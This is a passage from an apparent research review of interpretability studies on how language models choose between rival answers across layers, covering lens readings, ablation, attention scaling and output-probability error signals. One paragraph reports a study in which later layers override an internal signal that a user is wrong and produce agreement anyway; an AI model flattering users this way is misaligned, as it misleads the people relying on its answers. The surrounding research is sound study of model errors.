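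Early layers favour common words. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) tracked the top-ranked token through the layers of four models as the models continued Wikipedia passages. In the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, this token was one of the ten most frequent tokens over 75% of the time, compared with about a third of the time in the final output. Later layers replaced 60% to 80% of the early guesses, so an early change in the top-ranked token is not unusual. The team used the tuned lens, so the preference for common words persists despite the correction that this lens adds to the raw lens.

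These preferences also appear when a model picks from fixed options. In multiple-choice questions, Gupta and colleagues found that the option letters reached the top ranks within the first half of the network, and the model chose between them in the second half. Pythia-6.9B's top choice changed repeatedly across the layers, with some bias towards option A in the middle layers. When it classified film reviews, "positive" led on average until the last layer, so a correct answer of "negative" would often look like a late switch from "positive".

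The gender and syllogism items in the study by Hu and colleagues offer a better control, because the same two words serve as answers whether or not the item is tempting. These are the only two domains where change of mind did not rise on tempting items. The right answer still tended to take the lead later, so something delayed it, but these better-controlled domains provide the weakest evidence that the wrong answer leads first.

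Deng (2026), in *Wrong Before Right*, removes the word bias by comparing two short texts in each of 278 items. The texts differ in a single element, such as a negation, which swaps the right answer. Deng measures the margin between the two answer words in each text and subtracts one margin from the other. Suppose that in a middle layer, the margin of "yes" over "no" is 1.0 in the text where "yes" is right and 1.4 in the text where "no" is right. Both are positive, perhaps only because the lens overrates "yes". This bias is the same in both texts, so it cancels when the second margin is subtracted from the first. The difference of -0.4 shows that the texts have so far pushed the model the wrong way. If the final margins are 3.0 and -2.0, the difference is 5.0 and the model has recovered.

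Deng found such a dip across 17 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. To check whether it was an artefact, Deng also inserted vectors from the middle layers into a neutral prompt, which made the models produce the wrong word. Temporary support for a wrong answer can therefore be real, but its measured size depended heavily on the method. In Llama 3, the logit lens gave a dip of 0.72, while the insertion test gave only 0.023. Deng warns against using the raw lens to compare model families.

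The models answered at least 97% of these items correctly despite the dips. The dips did predict which answers would change when Deng damaged the late layers. With the contribution of the last 15% of layers switched off, Qwen2.5-7B changed its answer on 29.3% of the items with large dips in a task about who did what to whom, against 3.4% of those with small ones. Large dips did not predict whether a small change to the prompt would alter the answer (the correlation in the smallest model was about 0.08). A dip thus seems to indicate that an answer depends on a late correction, which an undamaged model usually makes.

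### Whether errors settle later

If questions differ mainly in how strong the evidence is, decisions made in later layers should be wrong more often. Kim, Yoo and Oh (2025) tested this in *On the Effect of Uncertainty on Layer-wise Inference Dynamics*, using five models of up to about 12 or 13 billion parameters and multiple-choice questions from 11 datasets. They used the tuned lens to read the probabilities of the option letters across layers, then averaged the chosen answer's probability curves separately for right and wrong answers.

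The two curves rose sharply at the same layers, but the curve for wrong answers stayed lower afterward. The curves therefore differed in how high the probability rose and hardly in when it rose. An output probability already gives the final height. But averages can hide reversals on single questions, and Kim and colleagues merged all the losing options into one curve, so their plots cannot show how close the strongest rival came.

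They also correlated the commitment layer with error for each model and dataset, counting versions with and without a supporting text separately. Of the 85 correlations in their table, 81 are positive and 58 are below 0.3. (Their text gives 97% and 80%, but the table gives 95% and 68%.) The highest is 0.48 and the average is 0.23. For comparison with the other error signals, a correlation of 0.23 corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.63 if half the answers are wrong and commitment layers follow bell curves of equal width for right and wrong answers.

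Wrong answers settle only slightly later than right ones, so the commitment layer alone would be a poor detector of errors. It might still catch errors that output probabilities miss, but Kim and colleagues did not test this. Wrong answers also end with lower probabilities, so some of the weak correlation may reflect information already in the output. They suggest that the difference in timing grows with competence, because it was larger on the datasets that a model handled better. This trend was significant in two of the five models and narrowly missed significance in a third. The two largest models showed no clear trend, which counts against the idea that the difference will grow as models improve.

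The correlation may be weak partly because most of a model's answers settle in the same few layers. *The Hard Decision Layer* (Vaithinathan Aravindan and Kejriwal, 2026) tested four models on 100 questions from each of four multiple-choice datasets. For each model and dataset, it looked for the layer where the average rank of the model's final choice improves most.

| Model | Usual layer | Layers in total | Exception |
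|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 18 | 32 | 23 on SuperGPQA |
| Mistral 7B | 20 | 32 | none |
| Qwen3 4B | 25 | 36 | none |
| Granite 3.3 2B | 32 | 40 | 33 on SuperGPQA |

SuperGPQA, which contains graduate-level questions, was the hardest of the four datasets. On the other three, each model's layer stayed the same whether the questions tested common sense or university subjects. Fine-tuning Llama and Qwen on such questions did not change their layers either, except that Llama's layer on SuperGPQA returned to 18.

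Qwen does appear to settle on its answer at this layer. On CommonsenseQA, a test of everyday knowledge, its accuracy by the logit lens jumped from 26%, about the level of guessing, to 87%, close to the final 86%. Llama's accuracy on the same dataset, by contrast, rose from 24% to 63% and then to 80%, so at least 17 of the 100 questions moved from a wrong leader to the right one after the supposed decision. On MMLU-Pro, the option that Llama finally chose had an average rank of only 1.97 at layer 18. Late changes of leader were common in Llama and on balance were corrections, so an error detector that flagged them would have produced more false alarms than detections of mistakes introduced by late layers.

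SuperGPQA may have been the opposite case, since Llama's accuracy fell from 41% to 32% after layer 23. But with only 100 questions, each figure is uncertain by nearly plus or minus 10 percentage points, so the fall could be chance. Choosing one layer for a whole dataset also doesn't identify the individual questions whose answers settle late. The option labels can also affect how much accuracy changes in the late layers. With Roman numerals, Qwen's accuracy rose from 57% at layer 25 to 77% at the end, while with letters it rose from 70% to 72%. The questions were equally hard, so the larger rise came from the labels.

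### Answers without fixed options

Multiple-choice labels may settle abruptly because the model has to turn a chosen option into a letter. In *The Shape of Wisdom*, Rana (2026) found an abrupt change in open questions as well. Rana asked four models 2,256 factual questions with 62 possible answers, such as "What country is Aníbal Ponce a citizen of?" For each answer, Rana calculated a centroid by averaging the internal vectors of all the questions to which the model had given that answer, right or wrong. Rana then measured how often the vector for a new question lay closest to the centroid of the answer the model was about to give.

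In Llama 3.1 8B, this share rose from 32% at layer 14 to 71% at layer 15. It also jumped within a single layer in the other models, but later in the network (62% to 71% of the way through, compared with 47% in Llama). Assigning answers at random gave a share of only 6% to 8%. Before the jump, the vectors already contained a little information about the answer, possibly from information the model had stored about the person or place named in the question. The jump was much smaller for sports, the only kind of answer that is not a name.

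Wrong answers gather around centroids just as right ones do. A question about an Argentine that the model wrongly answers with "Chile" ends up among the questions it correctly answers with "Chile". To find out whether the centroids affect the answer, Rana changed the vector $h$ of wrongly answered questions at one layer:

$$h' = h + (c_{\text{right}} - c_{\text{given}})$$

where $c_{\text{right}}$ and $c_{\text{given}}$ are the centroids of the right answer and of the one the model gave. Late in the network, this made the model give the right answer in 83% to 97% of cases, while random changes of the same size did so in 2% to 4%. Before the jump, it worked in at most 1% of cases. Late changes are large and close to the output, so they may partly write the answer in directly. But even where Rana matched the size of the changes, they worked better after the jump than before it. In Llama 3.2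 1B, a change of 17% of the vector's length corrected 36% of errors at the layer of the jump and at most 2% before it.

An accumulator model would predict gradual growth instead of a jump, at least for a single question with steady evidence. The jump fits better with attention heads retrieving the fact from earlier in the text and moving it to the last position in one step. Rana mentions this possibility but did not test it. But the vectors kept moving closer to their centroids for about ten more layers, so the answer may still gain support gradually after it arrives.

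Rana's last test comes closest to measuring a rival answer. A wrong answer is a near miss if the model picks the right one when given the same question with four options. In the three larger models, 52% to 60% of errors were near misses. Rana compared how well three scores separated near misses from other errors. The first is the rank of the right answer's centroid by distance from the vector at the layer of the jump. The second ranks the candidates by their probability in the model's output. The third is the model's confidence in its reply, measured as the average log-probability of the reply's tokens.

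| Model | AUROC of centroid rank | AUROC of output rank | AUROC of confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.77 | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.75 | 0.80 | 0.49 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.66 |

In near misses, the right answer typically ranked first or second among the centroids, compared with fourth to eighth in other errors. So the right answer was often a close rival halfway through the network. But it ranked about as high in the output, and slightly higher in three of the four models. Someone who compared the internal reading only with the model's confidence would have wrongly concluded that the reading held information missing from the output.

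The test also distinguishes between two groups of errors, not between errors and right answers. Calculating either rank requires knowing the right answer, so a user could compute only the third score, confidence, which did worst.

### Where right and wrong answers part

An error signal is more useful if it appears well before the output, but in *Semantic Gravity Wells* (Rana, 2026) it appeared only at the end. Rana asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct 2,500 questions with an obvious one-word answer and told it not to use that word. The model used the word anyway in 624 of its greedy answers. In random samples, the violation rate rose from 5% for words whose probability without the ban was below 0.2 to 44% for those above 0.8.

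For the most probable words, the logit lens showed no difference between failures and successes until layer 22 of 28. From there, the forbidden word's probability rose in both groups. In successes it peaked around layer 25 and then fell to a final value of 0.22, while in failures it kept rising to 0.86. Direct logit attribution showed that, in the last layer, the MLP raised the forbidden word's logit by 12.4 in failures and 9.7 in successes, while attention lowered it by 0.8 and 1.2, respectively.

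Here, therefore, the leading answer changes in the successes, while in the errors one answer seems to rise smoothly to high confidence. The two groups had to differ at the end, because Rana defined failure by the word's appearance in the answer. The informative result is that the last position gave no earlier sign of failure. Such readings are easy to get wrong, and Rana had to rerun all the experiments after finding mistakes in a first version, including one that applied the final rescaling twice when reading the last layer.

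*Even Heads Fix Odd Errors* (2025) reports a similarly late split in a single case, where the same question, whose right answer was 9.8, was asked in two formats. The readings for the two formats looked alike until layer 25 of 32. The probability of "9" then rose to 22.2% in the format that led to the right answer, while the other format gave "both" 36.5% and "9" only 0.3%.

Other errors form early. *Can We Read the Mind of an Audio LLM?* (2026) examined 73 clips that an audio model identified correctly from the sound but wrongly from a written caption. In 59% of these errors, the wrong concept was already dominant a fifth of the way through the network, and the model carried it forward unchanged. Only about 15% of the wrong answers first formed at the output layer. When models count the characters in a word, by contrast, late layers suppress correct answers that were available in earlier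 layers. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) attributes this mainly to the MLP in the final layer, which removed about 7.5% of the right answer's probability.

The pattern can also differ between models on the same task. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared prompts in which a user states a correct opinion with prompts in which the user states a wrong one. In Gemma 2 2B and Mistral 7B, the internal difference between the two kinds of prompt peaked before the last layer and then shrank, as if later layers had overridden a signal that the user was wrong and produced agreement anyway. In Llama 3.1 70B, the difference peaked in the last layer, so the lens showed no sign of a late override.

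No single rule about timing can cover all of these errors, but the direction of a late change may be more useful. *MLLMs Get It Right, Then Get It Wrong* (2026) studied models given an image and a text that contradicts it. Abrupt changes between layers occurred at similar depths in conflict errors and in items without conflict. But in 85% of the errors, the change was towards the text, while 89% of the right answers under conflict moved towards the image or held steady. One can measure this direction without knowing the right answer, but one must already know that the image is more reliable to treat a shift towards the text as a sign of error.

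Fedzechkina and colleagues used an even simpler measure of competition, counting how often the leading answer to their yes/no questions about images flipped between consecutive layers. The models flipped more often when the image was noisier or the object less conspicuous. This count could be used in practice, but it tracks image quality rather than whether the answer was wrong. Less conspicuous objects also lowered the final confidence, so the output alone may have contained the same information. Some of the trained detectors described later in the report use a finer measure, the entropy at every layer.

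### Long answers and layers that cancel each other

All of these readings depend on how early the lens can detect an answer. *Darkness Visible* (2026) compared the logit lens and the tuned lens on 204,800 tokens in a 12-layer model. After the seventh layer, the logit lens ranked the right token first 10.8% of the time and the tuned lens 19.0%, although both reached 39.0% at the end. A commitment layer measured with the logit lens may therefore be late because the lens missed the answer in earlier layers, not because the model computed it late.

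Answers of several tokens are harder to read this way. Hu and colleagues read only the first token of each answer, as most such studies do. If a model's two leading candidates are New York and New Delhi, both begin with the token "New", so the lens shows no competition. The lens can also show competition where there is none, when "the" and "New" are rival openings for the same answer. Gupta and colleagues found that in correct answers such as "New York City", the first token needed more layers than the later ones. A commitment layer averaged over the whole answer would therefore come earlier for longer answers, simply because they contain more of these later tokens.

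Opposing contributions also need a baseline, because layers in many models routinely cancel part of what earlier layers added. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found this in five of seven model families. They compared the vectors that successive layers add to the residual stream by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and -1 for opposite ones. The average for neighbouring layers was about -0.2, which means that the second layer removes about a fifth of what the first added if both vectors are equally long. Vectors from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or reinforced each other.

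When Patrawala and colleagues made one layer's contribution larger, the next layer opposed it more, roughly in proportion, so the disagreement between the layers is not a coincidence. Among the strongest directions in a layer's contribution, the next layer cancelled some almost completely and strengthened others by about half. The opposition between layers was absent early in training and appeared as training went on. GPT-2 and Microsoft's Phi models do not have it.

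Patrawala and colleagues suggest that a layer produces several features and the next layer, with more context, cancels those that do not fit. At the last three digits of "1,808,202", for example, a layer might produce features for "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next might keep only "million". This would be competition between candidates in a loose sense, but the team did not test the hypothesis. The features also need not be answers. The cancelling is strongest in the first two-thirds of the network, and much of it happens before a lens shows any answer.

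The main problem for error detection is that the effect is so common. In Llama 3.1 8B, it occurred at about 8 to 12 of the 31 pairs of neighbouring layers for a typical token. It was more frequent for numbers, dates and punctuation than for ordinary words, and every additional 1,000 tokens of context added roughly one more pair. A detector that counted opposing contributions would therefore rate a long prompt full of figures as more contested than a short one in plain words, even if the model was equally confident in both answers. The opposition would be informative only if it exceeded what is normal for that kind of token at that position and concerned the candidate answers themselves.

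## Experiments that alter rival pathways inside the model

A lens or a probe can find support for an answer even when that support doesn't affect the model's choice. In the garden-path study by Hanna and Mueller, the features that represented the two readings of a sentence played almost no role in the model's later answers about it. To find out whether a rival answer affects the output, researchers have to alter the pathway that supports it and see whether the output changes.

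### Ablation, patching and attention modification

Given the prompt "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", the model can copy "Google" from the first sentence or recall "Apple". Suppose "Google" has a logit of 12 and "Apple" has a logit of 11, and one attention head raises the logit for "Google" by 2.

Ablation removes the head's contribution, usually by setting it to zero. Google's logit then falls to 10 and the model answers "Apple". Zeroing can produce vectors that never occur in normal use, so a drop in performance may only mean that the change disrupted the model. Patching avoids some of this by swapping in the contribution that the same head makes on another prompt, for example one that names a different company. Attention modification is more precise. It keeps the head but multiplies the weight with which position $i$, here the last one, attends to position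 $j$, here "Google":

$$A_{ij} \leftarrow \alpha A_{ij}$$

An $\alpha$ of 0 blocks the information the head takes from "Google", and an $\alpha$ of 5 makes the head add five times as much of it.

A switch from "Google" to "Apple" shows that the head matters, but two processes could produce it. If components contribute to each logit independently, Google's logit falls to 10 and Apple's stays at 11. If Google's support was suppressing Apple's, Apple's logit also rises, perhaps to 11.5. Between these two candidates, Apple's probability goes from 0.27 to 0.73 in the first case and to 0.82 in the second. Because the probability rises either way, only the logits can distinguish the two processes, and even they shift a little when the final rescaling changes. If the suppression is mutual, weakening "Apple" must also raise Google's logit.

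### Recalling a fact or copying a false statement

In 2023, Yu and colleagues used examples about capital cities to study how models choose between a stored fact and a contradicting statement in the prompt. *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) tested a broader range of facts and is the source of the iPhone prompt. On 10,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small gave the copied answer 96% of the time, and Pythia-6.9B about 70% of the time. Neither the stored answer nor the copied one is plainly an error, since the word "Redefine" makes "Google" a reasonable continuation.

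In GPT-2, both answers gained support from layer to layer, and the copied answer, "Google", pulled ahead of the recalled one, "Apple", after about the fifth of the 12 layers. Attention heads contributed more to this lead than MLPs did. Two heads in the last two layers supplied about 70% of the total contribution against it. They attended to "Google" and lowered its logit, and they contributed less to the logit of "Apple" than the average head in their layers did.

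When Ortu and colleagues switched off both heads, the share of factual answers fell from 4.13% to 0.65%. When they instead multiplied the heads' attention to the copied word by 5, the share rose to 50%. This changed only two of GPT-2's 33,264 attention values. In Pythia, changing three values raised the share from 30% to 50%. They tried four multipliers and kept the one that produced the most factual answers.

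The two heads suppress a candidate answer. But they respond to the word "Google" in the prompt, and the experiment doesn't show that they also respond to the strength of "Apple". They might suppress "Google" just as much in a model that hadn't learned who developed the iPhone.

Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiments in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*. The original study was meant to include only facts that GPT-2 knew, but when the false statement was left out, the model ranked the right answer first on only 5,179 of the 10,000 prompts. The main findings held after the team removed the unsuitable prompts.

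The team also rephrased the second sentence as a question ("What company developed iPhone?"). The results for GPT-2 offer a rough test of mutual suppression:

| GPT-2's answer | Before | After strengthening the two heads |
|---|---|---|
| Stored fact | 2,158 | 2,751 |
| Copied statement | 2,171 | 175 |
| Anything else | 0 | 1,403 |

The copied statement lost 1,996 prompts, but the stored fact gained only 593. If the copied answer had been holding back the stored fact, the stored fact should have gained the most. Instead, most of the lost answers went to other words, as one would expect if the heads simply push down whatever the prompt has just mentioned. (The replication gives the share of factual answers after the change as 94%, but this leaves out the 1,403 other answers. Of all the prompts, it is 64%.)

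Rewording the prompt as a question was enough to raise the share of stored facts from 5% to 50%, as large an effect as the intervention. The results also varied by subject. More than half of the original GPT-2 prompts were about vehicles or computers, and many of these products' names include the maker's name, like the "Honda Aviator", so the model could have copied the "recalled" answer too. Strengthening the two heads made the factual answer win for vehicles, computers and one related category, but the false statement still usually won in all the others.

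In Llama 3.1 8B, the two answers also competed, but neither gained much support in the first 15 layers. About half of each final logit appeared in the last layer, which the team could not explain. Switching off the main copying head, or strengthening the two heads that most favoured the stored fact, raised the share of factual answers only from 15% to 22%. Llama may use more heads for this, or the logit lens may miss the important ones. Either way, a detector that monitored a few specialised heads in GPT-2 would not transfer to Llama.

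Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt (2023) had already shown in *Overthinking the Truth* that copying can also cause clear errors. They gave models up to 40 examples of a classification task with systematically wrong labels. GPT-J then classified 37.4% of new items correctly, but 47.7% when the researchers removed every layer after the sixteenth. When the example labels were correct, removing the same layers lowered accuracy by only 1.5 percentage points.

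The researchers traced part of the damage to five late heads that attended to the wrong labels of similar examples. Removing these heads closed 38.9% of the accuracy gap between prompts with right and wrong examples, averaged over 14 datasets, while removing random heads barely helped. On a toy task, the five heads raised the logit of the wrong label by 6.5 more than that of the right one. They strongly favored the wrong label, but this doesn't show that support for one label weakened the other.

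### Votes on closing brackets

*Failure by Interference* (Rai, Moran and colleagues, 2025) tested seven language models, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters, on closing brackets in code. For example, `print(str(str(123` needs three closing brackets. The models have single tokens for one, two, three and four closing brackets, so each item has four candidate answers. All seven models could close one or two brackets, but most did poorly on three and four, and the GPT-2 models got every four-bracket item wrong.

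Rai and colleagues used the logit lens to examine the contribution of each attention head and MLP neuron. A few components favoured the right token on several of the four tasks. Most did so on at most one, and many promoted wrong tokens along with the right one. The model's answer depends on the sum of these contributions, so the less reliable components can outweigh the more reliable ones.

Suppose that the reliable components favour the right token over its strongest rival by 2 and the rest favour the rival by 3. The right token's margin is then -1, so the model answers wrongly. Multiplying the reliable contributions by $\alpha$ changes the margin to $2\alpha - 3$, which is positive for any $\alpha$ above 1.5. This corrects the answer even though no component was suppressing another.

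To test this idea, Rai and colleagues ranked the components by their reliability on labelled examples and multiplied the most reliable ones by a factor between 1.1 and 2. Strengthening ten heads in GPT-2 XL raised its accuracy on three and four brackets from 0% to around 100%. With 60 heads strengthened, all the models came close to 100% on every task, except GPT-2 Small on four brackets. However, the test was narrow, because its items differed from the training items only in the number to be printed and so contained just four bracket patterns.

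The method helped less with arithmetic. Accuracy on multiplication rose from 14.4% to 34.7% in Pythia-6.9B and from 74.1% to 80.1% in Llama 3 8B, while GPT-2 XL still got every addition problem wrong. Strengthening components can't help if none of them promotes the right answer often enough.

Disagreement between components is a poor error signal here because it is also common when the model is right, but disagreement with one particular component could be a very good signal. One head in CodeLlama-7b favoured the right token almost 100% of the time, compared with 96% for the whole model, so when this head and the output disagree, the output is probably wrong. However, finding the head took labelled examples of the same task, and anyone who has found it could use its answer instead.

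Rai and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the components' contributions simply add up, and that it may miss components that suppress others. One of their results shows that components depend on each other. In GPT-2 Medium, strengthening ten reliable heads brought accuracy on brackets to about 100%, but accuracy fell to 4% when the team also strengthened five heads that pass information between earlier positions. These five heads cannot add to the final logits directly, so they must have changed what other components contributed.

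### Rival answers from elsewhere in the prompt

A rival answer can come from text unrelated to the question. In *Stochastic Chameleons*, Cheng, Cao and colleagues (2025) put unrelated statements before factual questions. After "Honda Civic, produced by Honda", Llama 3 8B gave the original language of the film *A Secret* as Japanese instead of French. The model seems to combine the kind of answer the question calls for (a language) with a feature of the wrong subject (Japan). The researchers checked 500 such context-based candidates by hand, and 71% fitted this description.

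The unrelated statements changed 38.3% of Llama's answers but lowered its accuracy only from 47.2% to 43.1%. Many of the changes must therefore have replaced one wrong answer with another, or corrections must have offset many of the new errors. *A Secret* is an example of a new error, but a detector that flagged every influence from the context would often flag questions the model would have got wrong anyway.

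To separate the two sources, Cheng and colleagues added noise to the words of the statement or the question and then restored the original vectors one at a time. Information from the question started to reach the last position around layer 8, and information from the statement around layer 17. Both pathways were active whichever answer won, but when the context-based answer won, the maximum effect of restoring the context pathway was about twice that of restoring the question pathway.

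The researchers then blocked attention to the context in layers 17 and 24, which flipped 465 of 1,000 answers that had come from it. Blocking attention to the question instead flipped 225 of 1,000 answers in the other direction. In the first group, the average probability of the context-based answer fell from 25.5% to 13.1%, and that of the question-based answer rose from 8.6% to 14.8%.

Part of this rise is automatic, because the probability that the context-based answer lost had to go to other tokens. If it had been shared among them in proportion to their existing probabilities, the question-based answer would have reached only about 10%. The additional gain could be a release from suppression, or it could arise because a head that can no longer attend to the context has more attention left for the question. In the second group, blocking layers 17 and 24 lowered the probability of the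 question-based answer by 8.4 percentage points, but blocking two random layers as a control lowered it by 5.7, so much of the effect was not specific to the chosen layers.

Context can displace a learned answer even when it offers no alternative. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) cites earlier work in which models stopped giving the answer they had learned in over 60% of cases when an unrelated passage came first. If that result holds, the loss of a learned answer is not in itself evidence that a competing answer displaced it.

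Passages in a prompt can also contradict each other. *Large Language Models in Resolving Contextual Knowledge Conflicts* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) presents 5,781 examples, including questions for which one passage is outdated or contains misinformation. For most kinds of conflict, a probe on Llama 3.1 8B could distinguish conflicting prompts from consistent ones with an AUROC above 0.85, yet the model answered only 20% to 28% of the reasoning questions correctly. The probe detects a conflict in the prompt, which is there however well the model resolves it, so the high AUROC is weak evidence of how well the probe would detect errors.

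The models relied too much on whichever passage came first. In summaries about different people or things with the same name, the first passage accounted for 69% of the measured influence on Llama's output, although there were about three passages on average. To correct this, Yang and colleagues averaged the internal vectors the model produced for each passage alone and shifted the vector for the combined prompt towards that average. Llama's accuracy rose from 19.5% to 38.7% on questions about outdated information and from 24.8% to 37.0% on questions with a faulty chain of reasoning.

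A general method that makes the model rely more on the whole context achieved most of this improvement, raising accuracy on the outdated-information questions to 34.7%. In GPT-OSS-20B, it did slightly better on these questions than the correction for position. The gains therefore do not clearly show that the first passage had been suppressing the others.

### Recognising a name and declining to answer

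Suppression is clearest in the choice between answering and declining. Claude 3.5 Haiku, an Anthropic model from 2024, appears to decline by default. Features that promote replies such as "I apologize" activate when a user asks a question, and an unfamiliar name activates them further. If the model recognises the name, other features suppress these declining features, and the model answers.

When asked which sport Michael Batkin plays, the model replies that it has no record of such a person. Strengthening the features for known answers makes it name a seemingly random sport instead. Weakening the same features on a question about the basketball player Michael Jordan sometimes makes it express uncertainty. *Knowledge Awareness and Hallucinations in Language Models* (Ferrando, 2024) likewise reports internal directions that track whether a model recognises a person or film. Steering the model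 along these directions can make it refuse to answer questions about subjects it recognises.

This arrangement fails when the model knows a name but not the fact in question. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, Claude 3.5 Haiku named a famous paper on image classification that Karpathy did not write. Some of the model's features for known names and answers were weakly active, and suppressing them strongly enough led it to decline to answer.

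The suppression seems to work mainly in one direction. Strengthening the features for unknown names did not make the model decline the question about Michael Jordan. The changes that did work were large compared with the features' normal activity, so these features are probably only part of the mechanism.

The main difficulty for error detection is that the suppressed rival is a refusal rather than another answer. Once a familiar name has suppressed the refusal, no other paper or sport may compete strongly with the invented answer, so a detector that looks for two close candidate answers could miss the error. Weak recognition of the name might be a better warning, but one traced example is not enough to tell how often it accompanies an error.

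### Independent votes or mutual suppression?

A single component does not always favour the same source, which makes it harder to describe the competition as a simple vote. *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (2025) found that half of the heads that most favoured the prompt over stored knowledge in one kind of conflict switched to favouring stored knowledge when the prompt presented the false claim more coherently. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) adds that the effects of several interventions do not necessarily add up. A component's effect thus depends on the input and on what earlier components have done.

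This is evidence against the components contributing independently, but it doesn't establish that the answers suppress each other. The combined effect can also differ from the sum of the separate effects because components duplicate each other's work. In Pythia-6.9B, Rai and colleagues found two separate sets of four heads, either of which could raise accuracy on the bracket task to about 100%, so strengthening both could add almost nothing.

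Many successful interventions cannot settle the matter because they change both candidates at once. *To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes a model that other researchers had fine-tuned to choose between the prompt and its stored knowledge. A single direction in one of the model's layers controlled this choice, which resembles the single running total in the drift-diffusion model. Rana's shifts between answer centroids have the same limitation, since each shift adds the right answer and subtracts the wrong one.

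A conflict between two facts stored in the same model would be a cleaner test, because neither answer appears in the prompt. *Where Knowledge Collides* (2026) studies such conflicts and reports that one intervention on selected heads succeeded 84% to 99% of the time, depending on the model. The heads can therefore control which answer the model gives. To show that the two answers suppress each other, researchers would still have to weaken the support for each fact in turn and check whether the other answer's logit rises in later layers.

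None of these experiments shows two candidate answers suppressing each other. The evidence fits a process in which interdependent pathways add to each answer's score, with one-way suppression in particular places, such as the GPT-2 heads that lower the score of a copied word. If models choose answers this way, the final margin between answers already reflects the combined contributions, and measuring them separately can improve error detection only if some are known to be more reliable than others.

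## Rival answers in the output distribution and in repeated samples

If separate pathways add up to one score per answer, as the interventions suggest, some of the competition between answers should still be visible in the output. Users can look for close rivals in the model's output probabilities or, if they can't see those, ask the same question several times and check whether the answers differ.

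### When the right answer loses with a large share of the probability

Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination as Commitment Failure*, asked Qwen and Llama models 3,000 short factual questions each. For every question, they listed the accepted names of the right answer and added up the probabilities of all the tokens with which those names can begin. If the model answered wrongly although this sum was at least 0.2, they called the error a commitment failure. (The term is unrelated to the commitment layer, because the measurement uses only the output.)

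In nine instruction-tuned models, the share of wrong answers that were commitment failures rose with model size, from a low of 16% in a Llama model with 1 billion parameters to a high of 47% in one with 70 billion. Thresholds between 0.1 and 0.4 gave different percentages but the same trend.

One of their examples is a question whose answer is Saint Basil's Cathedral. The model gave "Saint" a probability of 0.244, "C" 0.131 and "St" 0.115, and with a few rarer variants the right answer had 0.501 in total. But greedy decoding compares single tokens, so it chose "Mos", presumably the start of "Moscow", which had 0.312. "Mos" led "Saint" by $\ln(0.312/0.244) = 0.25$ in log probability, although the right answer's total led "Mos" by $\ln(0.501/0.312) = 0.47$. Adding up the token probabilities for each answer before choosing would have corrected this error.

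Such cases are rare. In errors where, as here, the model's first token cannot begin any accepted name, that token typically has more probability than all the right answer's tokens combined, 1.13 times as much in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model and 1.65 times as much in the largest. In the cathedral example, the ratio is only 0.62. When Yeom and colleagues added up the token probabilities for each answer and picked the answer with the largest total, they corrected 2.4% of these errors in the 70-billion-parameter Llama model and 1.8% in the 72-billion-parameter Qwen model. In the base models, which have no instruction tuning, they corrected 5.7% and 6.7%.

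Comparing these errors with correct answers can also overstate the importance of splitting. In a Qwen model with 9 billion parameters, the right answer's most probable token had an average probability of 0.26 in these errors and 0.78 in correct answers that also passed the 0.2 threshold. The right answer's total probability differed by about as much, at roughly 0.26 and 0.79. In most of the errors, the right answer had less total probability.

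Instruction tuning seems to make models more confident in their wrong choices. In the same kind of error, the wrong token's average probability rose from 0.31 in the smallest instruction-tuned Qwen model to 0.57 in the largest, and from 0.33 to 0.49 in Llama. In base models, that probability stayed near 0.30 at every size. The Llama figures are better evidence because the largest Qwen model belongs to an older generation than the others, and some of the small Qwen base models nearly always began with a line break, so their first token was not yet an answer.

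However, instruction tuning doesn't explain why commitment failures make up a larger share of wrong answers in larger models. Their share also rose with size in the Llama base models, from 18% to 40%, and in the largest Qwen model it was about the same with instruction tuning (41%) as without it (42%).

The main objection is that the 0.2 measures the probability of the right answer's first token, not the whole answer. In about 80% of commitment failures, the model's first token matched the right answer, but the model then continued with something else. If the right answer is Adam Smith and the model outputs "Adam Levine", the whole probability of "Adam" counts towards Adam Smith. If "Adam" has a probability of 0.60, of which 0.55 leads to Levine and 0.05 to Smith, the measure records 0.60 for an answer that the model would give 5% of the time. Yeom and colleagues acknowledge that the first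 token cannot distinguish such answers. In the largest Llama model, the second token also fitted an accepted name in 83% of these cases, as when the model outputs "George Washington Carver" instead of "George Washington".

Without these cases, commitment failures fall to between 2.9% and 10.2% of wrong answers. Even these figures may include some probability that belongs to other answers, since "Saint" could also begin "Saint Petersburg". But the right answer may have had high probability in some of the excluded errors. The results for full-sentence answers do not resolve this uncertainty because they are reported inconsistently. The paper's main text gives the average probability of the right answer as 0.77 when the model answers wrongly, while an appendix describes it as near zero.

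These sums cannot be used to detect errors, because computing them requires a list of the accepted names. The probability of the token the model produced can be computed without that list, and it predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.71 to 0.83 in the instruction-tuned models.

### The selection margin at the readout

*On the Tip of the Tongue*, which found that the right answer is often readable in the middle layers of a model that answers wrongly, also examined how it loses at the end. The selection margin is the logit of the right answer's first token $a$ minus that of its strongest rival $b$. Let $h$ be the final vector after rescaling, $\bar h$ its average over all the questions, and $u_a$ and $u_b$ the unembedding vectors of the two tokens. The margin then splits into two parts:

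$$M = \underbrace{\bar h \cdot (u_a - u_b)}_{\text{baseline}} + \underbrace{(h - \bar h)\cdot(u_a - u_b)}_{\text{specific to the question}}$$

Suppose the average vector gives the right token a logit of 5 and the rival a logit of 7, and the question adds 6 to the right token's logit and 5 to the rival's. The right token's baseline margin over the rival is -2, and the question raises it by only 1, so the rival still wins by 1.

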